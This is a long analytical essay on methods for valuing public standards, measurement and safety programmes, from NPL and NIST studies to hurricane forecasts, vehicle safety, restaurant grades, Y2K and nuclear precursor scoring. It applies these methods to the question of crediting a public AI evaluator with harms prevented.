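Olakojo measures growth, unlike survival, after the years of support, which is a better design. Employment in regularly supported firms grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than in the matched group, and fixed assets grew about 5 points faster. However, the matched group came from firms that had stopped using NPL's services by 2007 or had only light contact with it, and some may have stopped because business was poor. For fixed assets, Olakojo matched each supported firm with several others, partly "to maximise the treatment effect", and choosing a method on that basis tends to overstate the effect.

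Olakojo found that among firms whose own research spending was growing fastest, regular public support was associated with growth about 8.5 points lower. He suggests that public support may have replaced private research there, which bears directly on additionality. Public AI evaluation might likewise replace private testing by the developers that test most.

Olakojo then estimates that support added £164 million to the output of 288 firms, after subtracting what they bought from others. He weights the growth in capital and employment by their shares of output, 40% and 60%, then adds a 4% rise in the return on capital and a 7.1% wage premium without weighting either. The four figures add up to 14.9% of the firms' £1.1 billion of output. His own formula gives the last two the same weights as the first two, which would lower the total to 9.7%, or about £107 million.

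The wage premium is doubtful. It comes from only 587 moves by workers into supported firms from elsewhere, but the calculation applies it to everyone the firms employed. Olakojo also notes that these firms pay more to attract skilled people from other firms, whose output presumably falls. Without the wage premium and the return on capital, the estimate would be about £42 million.

### Productivity and the number of standards

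Other economists avoid the problem of matching by looking at a whole country. Spencer and Temple (2013), in *Standards, Learning and Growth in Britain*, studied the period from 1931 to 2009. They assumed that output per worker depends on capital per worker, a steady trend and the number of standards in the catalogue of the British Standards Institution (BSI):

ln(Y/L) = c + λt + γ ln(S) + α ln(K/L).

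Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital, S is the number of standards and t is time. The coefficient γ is the percentage rise in productivity associated with 1% more standards, which they estimated at 0.08. The catalogue grew by 4.8% a year, so its growth was associated with about 0.38 percentage points of annual productivity growth (0.08 × 4.8), or 21% of the total. *The Economics of Standardization* (Swann, 2010) reviewed such studies for Britain, Germany, France, Canada and Australia and put the share at between one-eighth and one-quarter.

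McWilliams and McWilliams (2022) give a much higher figure for Britain in *The contribution of standards to the UK economy*, crediting standards with 38% of the country's productivity growth since 2000. They work for Cebr, an economics consultancy, and BSI commissioned the report. They started from a survey of 1,000 firms rather than a regression, and estimated from the answers that standards as a whole raise productivity by 6.9%. The catalogue of standards grows by about 4.3% a year, so they multiplied the two figures to get a gain of 0.3% from each year's new standards. They fed this into a model of the British economy, along with estimated effects on trade, and used earlier regressions only to check that 6.9% was plausible.

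The 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the survey if it applies to every year since 2000. Over twenty years it adds up to about 6%, nearly all of the 6.9% that firms gained from all standards in use, old and new. But if the catalogue grew by 4.3% a year throughout, it was already more than two-fifths of its current size in 2000, and the newer standards would account for a gain of only about 4%.

The survey answers also mix gains to firms with gains to the country. About 67% of firms said standards raised their production costs, and 76% said they could charge higher prices. A higher price may reflect a better product, but if it doesn't, the firm gains at its customers' expense. McWilliams and McWilliams acknowledge that higher prices may explain part of the extra revenue firms reported. Yet in their model, a year's new standards lower consumer prices by about 0.4%.

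The regressions do not depend on firms' opinions, but they have to separate the effect of standards from other trends. British productivity and the number of British standards both rose over most of the twentieth century, and any two quantities that rise for decades will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Menon Economics' *Macroeconomic effects of European standardisation* finds that 13 indicators of sustainable development tend to improve as the number of relevant European standards rises. Standards may have helped, but the same pattern would appear if the improvements had other causes.

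Spencer and Temple tested whether productivity, capital and standards rose together only by coincidence. If so, they should have drifted apart eventually. Instead, they kept returning to a stable relationship, which economists call cointegration. That is good evidence against pure coincidence, but another factor, such as innovation or better education, could link them.

Causation might also run backwards. An industry growing more productive brings out new products, and its engineers then write standards for them. Spencer and Temple checked whether the number of standards responded when productivity moved away from its usual relationship with the other two series, and found no sign of this. That makes simple feedback less likely but doesn't rule out anticipation. If a committee writes a standard for a machine it expects factories to install three years later, the standard comes before the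 rise in productivity even if the machine would have caused the whole rise anyway.

Spencer and Temple are cautious about their own result for a similar reason. They write that standardisation "cannot easily be separated from other factors" in productivity growth, and do not argue that standards had an independent effect. Standards Norway also warns in *Questions and answers about the report on the value of standardisation* that causation "may go both ways". Menon Economics' *Macroeconomic benefits of standardisation* (2023) associates standards with €2.6 billion of yearly GDP growth in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands, but given these warnings, this is best read as a correlation.

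The results also change with the period. For Ireland, Cebr credited standards with 9.7% of productivity growth from 1964 to 2005 and 17% from 2006 to 2013. The measure is also crude, since a standard for paint counts as much as one for wireless networks. Much of the growth in BSI's catalogue after 1990 came from European standards, and Spencer and Temple think some of those mattered little to British producers.

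As with the encryption standard, the value of the standards differs from the value of the body that publishes them, because British industry would presumably have written some standards without BSI. In the United States, engineering societies and large companies wrote many standards without a comparable central body.

### Crediting a programme with too much

Analysts who interview a programme's users face the same question of what others would have done. NIST's *Toward a Standard Benefit-Cost Methodology for Publicly Funded Science and Technology Programs* compares several studies of its former Advanced Technology Program, which paid part of the cost of companies' research. In these studies, researchers used their best judgement to decide what would have happened without the programme, usually after interviewing the companies. The companies behind a new detector for breast scans said there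 would have been no project without the programme, so the study credited the programme with all the project's benefits. That may have been true, but companies that hope for more public money have a reason to say so.

Some companies told NIST that they would have done the work anyway, but more slowly and with less chance of success. Ignoring this can make an estimate far too high. Suppose an invention is worth $10 million a year forever, and a public programme brings it forward by two years. At a discount rate of 7%, the invention is worth $143 million, but having it two years sooner is worth only $18 million. An analyst who assumed that nobody else would ever have made it would overstate the programme's value about eightfold.

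Joint work is also hard to value. One study covered a photonics project that the programme and the National Science Foundation had funded in similar amounts. The company believed that neither would have paid without the other, and the study credited the programme with half the benefits. Strictly speaking, each agency's counterfactual value was then the whole benefit, because the project would have failed if either had withdrawn. This is the reverse of the earlier case, in which either of two testing teams could have found a flaw alone.

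The right figure depends on the decision. Suppose a $10 million benefit required the work of two agencies. A government considering whether to cut one agency should count all $10 million as at risk, but a government adding up the value of both must count it only once. If each agency publishes its own study and claims full credit, the two reports add up to $20 million.

Estimates based on sales, like those based on jobs, can be too high because they count gains that one company makes at another's expense. In an NPL survey that Qureshi and colleagues cite, 920 businesses credited £500 million of sales to innovations that would not have succeeded without the public laboratories. Suppose that making the products cost 80% of their price, and that half the sales would otherwise have gone to British rivals with the same margins. The sellers would have gained £100 million in profit and their rivals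 would have lost £50 million, so the net gain would be £50 million plus whatever customers gained from better or cheaper products.

Sponsorship makes all these errors more likely to overstate value. BSI paid for the 38% estimate, and NPL's own staff wrote its studies. Olakojo says his study was meant to provide evidence for the government's 2024 spending review, and that such evidence would strengthen the case for continued funding. A sponsor can bias the results without altering any figures, because it chooses which projects to study and often which users to approach, and the analyst it hires has little reason to doubt a favorable answer.

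### What the estimates leave out

Other errors understate value. NIST's 16 studies include benefits only in the industries that received its work directly, although measurement often helps people much further down the supply chain. NPL calibrates reference instruments for commercial laboratories, which in turn calibrate equipment for testing companies and factories. Qureshi and colleagues put the British calibration market at about £250 million a year and the testing, inspection and certification that it supports at about £14 billion. A study of only NPL's direct customers would miss many of the people who depend on its accuracy.

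Comparisons between firms can miss these benefits too. A firm in the matched group may rely on instruments that trace back to NPL even if it has never bought anything from NPL. Some of Olakojo's comparison firms had also attended NPL's training courses or events. If the instruments, courses or events helped these firms, the gap between the two groups understates NPL's benefit.

Adding up the savings of every firm along the chain would risk the same double counting as in the encryption study. If better calibration saves a testing company £1 million and competition forces it to pass the saving on to a factory, an analyst who asks both firms what they saved could count £2 million.

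These studies also miss future uses. The first study of role-based access control gave a ratio of 109 in 2001, and the second gave 249 in 2010. The two may have used different methods, but an early study of a technology cannot count most of its eventual users. The studies also leave out benefits that nobody could quantify, and there were many of these in the encryption study.

Some benefits are hard to combine with company profits. Qureshi and colleagues report that more accurate radiotherapy doses, which NPL helped to achieve, led to successful treatment for about 15 more prostate cancer patients a year. They also credit the laboratories' monitoring with avoiding greenhouse gas emissions worth £67.8 million between 2016 and 2020. They present both separately from their main estimate, in which each pound of public spending produces net benefits of £12.79 on average and £8.04 at the margin.

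The most important benefit these studies omit, for AI evaluation, is prevented harm. A company may not know which attacks would otherwise have succeeded, and the people those attacks would have hurt do not know that they escaped. Prevented harm is one benefit among many for most measurement programmes, but it would be most of a public evaluator's value, so an estimate that left it out would be almost meaningless.

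### When a ratio is a lower bound

NIST defends its list by saying that the studies count only direct recipients and add no multiplier for effects elsewhere, so together they are a good indicator of its impact. When NIST called the encryption estimate a minimum, it went further, treating the omitted benefits as proof that the true figure must be higher. The omissions are real, and some are probably large, which makes the argument attractive.

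It fails if the counterfactual is wrong, because the same mistake affects the benefits that the study missed. Let M be the benefits that a study measured, U the benefits it left out, and a the share of both that would not have occurred without the programme. If the study treated everything it measured as additional, the true benefit is a(M + U). The measured figure is a lower bound only if

a(M + U) ≥ M, or U/M ≥ (1 − a)/a.

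| Share that is truly additional | Omitted benefits needed for the measured figure to be a lower bound |
|---|---|
| 80% | At least a quarter of the measured benefits |
| 50% | At least equal to the measured benefits |
| 25% | At least 3 times the measured benefits |
| 10% | At least 9 times the measured benefits |

If industry would have adopted a similar standard within a few years, distant users would have received most of the benefits by then anyway. Counting those benefits therefore doesn't offset the overstatement that comes from assuming no replacement would appear.

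The defence also assumes that studies leave out only benefits. But they often omit users' spending on new equipment, rivals' lost profits and private research that public work displaced, all of which count against a programme. The defence is much weaker once an analyst has scaled up the benefits to cover a whole industry, because the total then already includes many of the missing users.

NIST's argument is strongest when it is about whether one well-studied project paid for itself. If the measured benefits clearly would not have happened without the project, and all the costs are counted, finding more beneficiaries can only strengthen the case. But the benefits left out of a study of one successful project are not evidence about the value of projects NIST did not choose to study.

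## How is a public warning or test valued when the harm is common enough to count?

When a harm is common, analysts can count how often it happens to people with and without a warning or safety test, even though nobody can name the people who were saved. These counts are better evidence than asking companies to imagine what would have happened otherwise. Economists and statisticians have made such comparisons for hurricane forecasts, car safety equipment and restaurant inspections. Even with good records, they can credit a programme with an improvement that had another cause.

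### Hurricanes stronger than the forecast

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, valued US forecasts using the 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland from 2005 to 2022. For each county and storm, they compared the official wind forecast from the last three days before landfall with the actual wind. They counted damage to property and crops, federal spending on repairs, and deaths. They valued each death at $9.39 million, using the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death.

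Officials acted on the forecasts. Counties forecast to get winds above 30 metres per second received $36 million more in federal money for emergency protection than counties forecast to get almost no wind. Molina and Rudik also found that, among counties with similar actual winds, damage was about $220 million higher where the forecast was 8 to 10 metres per second too low than where it was roughly right, presumably because people had prepared less.

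Better forecasts also spare people unnecessary precautions, most of which Molina and Rudik could not observe. They assumed that people choose the precautions that minimise their total expected cost. At that point, spending slightly more on precautions would save only as much damage as it cost, so the value of a slightly better forecast can be worked out from the losses alone. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution,

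value of a small improvement = 2σβ × (reduction in σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and β is the rise in losses for each unit of squared error. In counties with hurricane-force winds, β was about $5.5 million. The average σ was 1.4 metres per second, so an improvement was worth about $15 million per metre per second. A typical year's progress, 0.046 metres per second, was worth about $700,000 for each of these counties in each storm.

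In 2007, Congress ordered a project to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in forecast wind speed had been shrinking by 0.4% a year before the project, and shrank by 3% a year afterwards. Molina and Rudik estimated what the 26 later hurricanes would have cost if the slower trend had continued, and found that the faster progress had cut costs by 19%, or $2 billion per storm.

The estimated value of faster progress in forecasting is about $52 billion, and the project spent about $250 million from 2009 to 2019. Dividing the first figure by the second would give a ratio of about 200, but it would credit the project with everything that improved forecasts after 2007. Better satellites and computer models also contributed, and some of them would have arrived anyway. The project's share of the $52 billion is unknown.

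The damage figures may count some losses twice. Molina and Rudik list identical damage for Gustav and Ike, which both struck in September 2008, and for three other pairs of storms that shared a month. Their loss database records damage by month, so both storms in each pair seem to have been given the full monthly total. If so, about $40 billion of the $377 billion in recorded damage appears twice. The comparison between counties may also miss some differences between storms. A hurricane that strengthens just before landfall, as Katrina did, is likely to have a forecast that is too low and may also bring a larger storm surge, which Molina and Rudik did not measure directly.

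The estimated saving per storm depends heavily on which storms the study includes. An earlier version, Molina and Rudik (2023), covered only major hurricanes and put the saving at $5 billion per storm, also 19% of costs. Climate Econometrics' *Spiralling costs* (2020) reports a separate estimate, by the economist Martinez, that better forecasts avoided about $82 billion of damage from 1970 to 2015.

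Surveys give a much lower value. In studies that Molina and Rudik cite, households in exposed areas valued recent forecast improvements at about $300 million a year, whereas $52 billion over 15 years is about $3.5 billion a year. Households may not know how much damage a forecast prevents, and they do not bear all of that damage. User surveys can therefore undervalue protection, although the survey behind the encryption study probably overvalued it.

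### Deaths that safer cars prevented

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has recorded every fatal crash in the country since 1975. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) used these records to estimate that safety equipment in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012.

The estimate comes from comparing vehicles built just before and just after a model gained a piece of equipment. For steel beams in car doors, NHTSA compared deaths in single-vehicle side impacts, where the beams should help, with deaths in frontal crashes, where they should not. The last two model years without beams had 2,505 side-impact deaths and 4,325 frontal deaths, and the first two years with them had 2,137 and 4,303. The ratio of side to frontal deaths fell 14%, from 0.579 to 0.497.

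Kahane then worked backwards from the deaths that still occurred. If equipment prevents a share e of deaths in a given type of crash, and F people died despite having it, it saved F × e/(1 − e) people. He illustrated this with drivers in head-on crashes, removing the newest equipment first.

| Equipment in the car | Deaths | Lives saved by the newest item |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering column, seat belts, air bags | 381 | 129 |
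| Collapsible steering column, seat belts | 510 | 369 |
| Collapsible steering column | 879 | 121 |
| None | 1,000 | – |

The order in which items are removed changes each item's share of the 619 lives but not the total. Kahane credits seat belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012, while NHTSA's official figure is 12,174. The official figure is the number of extra deaths if nobody had worn a belt but cars had kept their other equipment. Kahane's is higher because he removes the newer equipment before the belts, which leaves more deaths for the belts to prevent.

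A simple comparison over time would have given vehicle equipment far too much credit. At the 1960 death rate per mile, about 113,000 occupants of cars and light trucks would have died in 2012, instead of 21,696. Kahane attributes 27,518 of the roughly 91,000 fewer deaths to vehicle equipment. Much of the rest presumably came from changes he leaves out, such as safer roads, less drunk driving and better emergency care.

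Inferring survivors whom nobody can identify is sound if the estimates of effectiveness are right, though Kahane calls it a "leap of faith." A larger weakness is the assumption that everything else would have stayed the same. Kahane points out that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have driven less at dangerous times.

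The estimate of 613,501 lives saved also measures the value of the equipment, not of the agency or its rules. Kahane counts equipment that manufacturers installed before a standard required it, and some that no standard ever required. Seat belts account for more than half the total. The number of lives saved per year rose most steeply, from about 4,800 in 1984 to 11,300 in 1988, when states made people wear seat belts.

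### Crash-test scores

Crash-test ratings are a closer match to AI evaluations than safety equipment is, because ratings and evaluations both work only if somebody acts on them. NHTSA has published crash-test results for car buyers since 1979. Kahane's review covers improvements linked to the frontal tests in cars without air bags, but lists the frontal ratings of cars with air bags and the side-impact ratings as not evaluated.

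Some evidence suggests that side-impact scores predict deaths. NHTSA scored cars by the force on a dummy's chest, then compared two-door cars with good and poor scores, again using frontal deaths as the control. In the cars with poor scores, 812 people died in side impacts and 760 in frontal crashes. In those with good scores, the figures were 528 and 654, which means 24% fewer side-impact deaths relative to frontal ones. Scores for four-door cars had no significant relationship with deaths, perhaps because most of the scores were similar. A test can therefore help predict harm for one group of products but be nearly useless for another.

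Even a test that predicts deaths may not have prevented any. The average chest score in two-door cars improved from 110 in the 1980s to 97 in 1993 and 72 in 1997. A standard that took effect in stages from 1994 required 90 or less. Manufacturers had known for years that a standard was coming, so the improvement before 1994 might have been a response to it. Counting only the improvement since 1994 would miss any such response, but crediting the standard with the whole improvement assumes that manufacturers would have done nothing without it.

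### How restaurant grades got credit for safer eggs

Los Angeles County began putting hygiene grades in restaurant windows in January 1998, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, that an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

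Inspectors might have become more generous once grades affected restaurants' income, so Jin and Leslie used the fall in hospital admissions as evidence that kitchens were really cleaner. In 1998, food-related admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. As a further control, they used admissions for other digestive disorders, which restaurant hygiene should not affect.

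Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. It hit Southern California, peaked around 1994 and was still fading when grading began. Its main source appears to have been one large egg ranch, and egg producers had responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules. Northern California had no such outbreak, so it had no similar decline.

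Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grades. This placebo test should have shown no effect, because there was no treatment, but the estimated effects were about as large as those in Los Angeles.

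The model also wrongly assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. After grading began, food-related admissions fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 8% to 9% in both. Since the changes in Los Angeles matched those elsewhere in the region, the estimated effect of grading should be about zero. The model estimated a fall of about 24% because it fitted one average trend to both kinds of admissions in the comparison counties.

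Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with northern and central California. They acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this unlikely. The decline began years before the grades and was just as large across a region of 55,000 square miles. The estimated effects also appeared in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most restaurants. The outbreak is a much better explanation, especially given the direct evidence of contaminated eggs.

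Grades may still have had an effect. Ho and colleagues compared food-related admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of Southern California and estimated that mandatory grading cut admissions by about 4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 21% to a rise of 17%, so the data are still consistent with the original estimate of a 20% fall. They did not re-examine the effects on revenue and inspection scores. But without the hospital result, it is harder to tell whether the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors.

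By then the claim had influenced policy. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grades since the original study, and officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

### Buildings and modelled losses

To value protection against floods, earthquakes and storms, the US National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit that Congress set up, takes the known frequency of each hazard, models the damage with and without the protection, and divides the expected savings by the cost. This method does not require observing losses in protected and unprotected places. The table applies it to an invented house that could be raised above flood level for $30,000.

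| Flood | Yearly chance | Damage without raising | Damage after raising | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | $20,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Medium | 2% | $80,000 | $10,000 | $1,400 |
| Severe | 0.5% | $200,000 | $80,000 | $600 |

The house saves an expected $4,000 a year. Over 50 years, at a 3% discount rate, that has a present value of about $103,000, or $3.40 for each dollar spent. At 7%, the saving drops to $1.80 per dollar.

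This method can value protection against a flood that the house has never experienced, because river records show how often such floods occur and engineers have seen what water does to similar houses. But the savings come from a model, so the ratio is too high if raised houses suffer more damage than engineers expect or if owners would have raised them anyway. Checking the ratio requires data on real floods.

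### What an outcome study needs

Counting avoided harm requires repeated events, recorded losses, and variation in who had the protection. That variation must also be unrelated to other causes of the harm, a condition the restaurant study did not meet. Researchers can build hazard models without some of this evidence, but only by using frequencies and damage estimates from other places and times.

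The number of events needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose an analyst compares two equal periods, before and after a programme begins, and nothing else changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a proportional fall r at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent events expected in the first period must be about

n = 7.84 × (2 − r)/r².

| Fall in the harm | Events needed in the first period |
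|---|---|
| 50% | 47 |
| 20% | 350 |
| 10% | 1,500 |
| 2% | 39,000 |

These must be separate events, not just separate victims. If victims come in groups of 20 with a common cause, detecting a 20% fall requires data on about 7,000 victims. Los Angeles had only 213 hospital admissions for salmonella in an average year from 1995 to 1999, and some of those came from the same outbreaks. Ho and colleagues found that better study designs could not reliably detect even large effects in such data.

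### Which AI harms can be counted

Fraud is the most promising candidate among AI harms. It is frequent, banks can record victims' losses, and safeguards differ between models and change on known dates. If a public evaluator finds that one model will write convincing scam messages and the developer fixes it, an analyst could compare scams involving that model with scams involving other models. Routine cyberattacks, such as phishing and attempts to break into poorly protected websites, also happen often enough to count.

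The hard part would be learning which model, if any, the criminal used. A bank knows money was stolen but usually not what software wrote the message. Developers' usage records contain some of the missing evidence, but they don't cover models that criminals run on their own computers. Better reporting could also make the harm seem to grow while a programme is beginning to reduce it.

Unlike hurricanes, criminals also adapt. Suppose two models each contribute to 1,000 frauds a month, and a developer closes a loophole in one of them. That model's frauds fall to 600, but 300 of the other 400 move to the second model, raising its total to 1,300. An analyst who compared the two models would credit the fix with preventing 700 frauds a month, when it prevented only 100. To avoid this error, the analyst would have to count fraud across all models, where a small effect is harder to separate from other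 changes.

An evaluator that could not test every model or safeguard at once could make the comparison fairer by choosing at random which to test first. Otherwise, it might start with the models where fraud was already about to fall. Criminals could still switch models, and the comparison would be small because there are only a handful of leading developers.

The effect of testing is harder to measure for large cyberattacks that shut down hospitals or power supplies. With dozens of attacks a year, an analyst might be able to tell that testing had halved them, but not that it had cut them by a tenth. One flaw in widely used software could also cause many attacks at once and distort the count. An AI-assisted biological attack that killed thousands, or the loss of human control over an advanced AI system, does not meet the conditions because there is no series of past cases to compare. An analyst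 cannot assume that a safeguard that cuts fraud by 10% will also cut the risk of such a disaster by 10%, because the people, skills and safeguards involved are different.

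## How can prevention be credited when the disaster never happened?

A quiet record does put a ceiling on the probability of a disaster, though a high one when the record is short. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the ceiling for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and the same formula works for years without a catastrophe. If the yearly probability is p and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

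(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Years without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 149 | 2% |

Britain's AI Security Institute is three years old. At 95% confidence, three years without a disaster rule out only yearly disaster probabilities above 63%. Even if the yearly probability were 20%, three years would pass without a disaster about half the time. The 63% bound also assumes that the risk stays the same each year, which is unlikely while models improve every few months. If the first two years carried no risk, the record would be consistent with a risk of up to 95% in the third.

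A record with no catastrophes is consistent with as many as three expected catastrophes over the period observed, whether we count years or something more numerous. For example, if people have held a billion conversations with AI models and none has led to a catastrophe, the upper bound is about three in a billion per conversation, which still allows for three expected catastrophes over a billion conversations.

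The evaluator's value depends on the difference between the probability of disaster with it and without it. The record covers only one of these, so even a low ceiling would not measure that value. In the invented example from the start, the evaluator cuts the yearly probability from 2% to 1.4%, a fall of 30%. By the formula for comparing two periods, detecting that fall would take about 148 disasters in the first period. At 2% a year, that means waiting about 7,400 years before setting up the evaluator and about as long again afterwards.

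The absence of harm can be evidence that protection works when the risk without it is high and well known. Up to 31% of patients on a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. Carter and Woolson calculate that if seven patients take a protective treatment alongside cisplatin and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. For AI catastrophes, nobody knows the risk without protection.

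There may also have been more misuse than the record shows. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked for it. The same question applies to AI misuse, because an attacker who used an AI model to plan a serious crime and failed might leave no sign of having done so.

### A date that tested every computer

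When time alone provides little evidence, an analyst can look for places that lacked the protection. The best-known case is the year 2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read "00" as 1900 and stop working or produce wrong results. Governments and companies spent heavily on checking and repairing them, and the date passed with only minor faults.

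In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug was wasted. Estimates ran to A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. His main evidence came from places that had done much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the bug, as did many small businesses and schools elsewhere. None of them suffered serious failures. Quiggin concluded that a few critical systems needed repair in advance, and that the rest should have been fixed only if they broke, as with other software faults.

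Quiggin thought the evidence was good enough by mid-1999 to change course. Gartner, a consultancy, had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. No critical system had failed, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. But zero critical failures in 1999 are consistent with an expected number as high as three, which on Gartner's split would mean five or six in 2000. Organisations had also repaired some systems by then, so the record did not show what would have happened without the repairs.

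The comparison between countries is stronger because, unusually, the date that triggered the bug arrived for every computer at once. A faulty system could not avoid it for years by chance, so when unrepaired systems in Italy kept working, that was evidence about how dangerous the bug was.

### Fixes made elsewhere

One reply from defenders of the spending was that the lightly prepared countries relied less on computers. Quiggin accepted this for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy, and pointed out that countries with older machines should have had more trouble with two-digit dates.

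A better reply is that the countries that started late used work done by those that started early. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded to coordinate national efforts, reported that repairs to large business computers cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996. Forecasters expected more than $4 by 1998, but automatic tools cut the cost to a few pennies. Early testers also found that only a few kinds of equipment carried serious risks, so later starters knew where to look. Some help was more direct. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news article reposted by the Cult Education Institute, reports that Motorola paid for extra support to keep paging and radio networks in Italy running over the New Year.

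If this is right, Italy was not really an unprotected country. Suppose, with invented figures, that two identical countries would each lose $8 billion if neither prepared. The first starts early and spends $2 billion finding the faults and developing tools, then $8 billion on repairs. The second waits, uses the same tools and spends $1 billion on repairs. Neither suffers any damage. The first country's initial $2 billion protects both countries, and it wastes only $7 billion, because its repairs could have cost $1 billion. But if we simply compare the two countries, all $9 billion of its extra spending looks wasted.

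Quiggin answered that borrowed knowledge could not have helped much if safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices. He also asked why Australia had not borrowed it too, which is a fair question for any one country but not for all of them, since some country had to develop the knowledge first. His first point is stronger. Looking back 25 years later in *Y2K*, he recalls people checking fax machines and microwave ovens, and the benefit of sharing tools with other countries cannot justify those checks.

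*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the American effort, which cost about $100 billion, had been necessary, but some of the report's evidence supports Quiggin. Experts had predicted in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2% to 3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside equipment such as lifts) would fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. The committee also found that many countries had turned their computers' clocks back, switched to manual operation or put extra staff on standby, all of which were cheap precautions.

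The Cooperation Center tried to compare spending using an index that adjusted each country's costs for its number of automated systems. The index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, with no obvious difference in results. The center partly attributed the gap to countries that were more dependent on computers spending proportionately more, but the adjustment should already have removed much of that effect. Its other explanations, that some countries' costs were less visible and that late starters paid less, are more plausible.

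The evidence suggests that early testing and the repair of critical systems were worthwhile and that much of the rest was not. Nobody can say how much, because neither Australia nor the United States compared the costs and benefits afterwards.

A similar comparison for AI would have the same problem, but worse. When British testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it, users in countries with no evaluator of their own get the fix on the same day, so comparing Britain with France would reveal almost nothing about the value of British testing. An analyst could compare models that public evaluators tested with models they did not. But there is no date on which every model faces a capable attacker, so an untested model may have caused no catastrophe only because no such attacker has targeted it yet.

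### Two explanations for the same quiet day

Officials treated the smooth date change to 2000 as proof that their Y2K work had succeeded. USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K* (2000) reports that John Koskinen, who led the White House effort, drew this conclusion, and the UK government wrote in its report that "the hard work paid off". Others took the same outcome as proof that there had never been much danger. The outcome alone could not prove either conclusion, as the invented probabilities below show.

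| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of a quiet day if true | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bug was mostly harmless | 33% | 100% | 49% |
| The bug was dangerous and the repairs worked | 33% | 95% | 46% |
| The bug was dangerous and the repairs failed | 33% | 10% | 5% |

A quiet day nearly rules out failed repairs, but it barely helps distinguish a harmless bug from a successful repair effort, because either would produce a quiet day. A quiet year for AI is even less informative because, as the earlier example showed, it is almost as likely with a useless evaluator as with a working one.

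The two sides of the debate over the Y2K bug disagreed in advance about what would happen in unprepared countries. Taskforce 2000, a British private-sector body, told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year, while Quiggin and other sceptics expected little trouble there. The sceptics were right, which is stronger evidence than the lack of disruption in countries that had prepared. Quiggin had a reputation to defend because he had taken a public position in 1999, but his prediction could have failed.

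People inside organisations had little reason to argue for waiting at the time. As Quiggin points out, a manager who did so would save some money if nothing broke and be blamed if something did. A manager who argued for checking everything could always credit the checks if nothing broke. Staff at a public AI evaluator can likewise credit their work for each year without a disaster, and a finance ministry looking for savings can just as easily argue that the work was unnecessary.

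### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can learn from years without a disaster by studying precursor events, which are incidents that could have become disasters had further safeguards failed. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to a 1978 review committee that wanted more use of operating data, and to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island a year later.

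Nuclear plant operators must report certain faults and shutdowns by law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 165 such reports for 2024, and initial screening removed 141 of them. When an incident needs a full analysis, analysts use a risk model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures that would damage the reactor core and the probability of each. They change the model to match what went wrong and recalculate the probabilities.

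If the reactor shut down unexpectedly, the score is the probability that such an event would have led to core damage. If equipment was faulty but nothing else happened, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage while the fault lasted. The commission counts an event or fault with a score of at least one in a million as a precursor, except for some routine shutdowns. A score of at least one in a thousand makes it a significant precursor.

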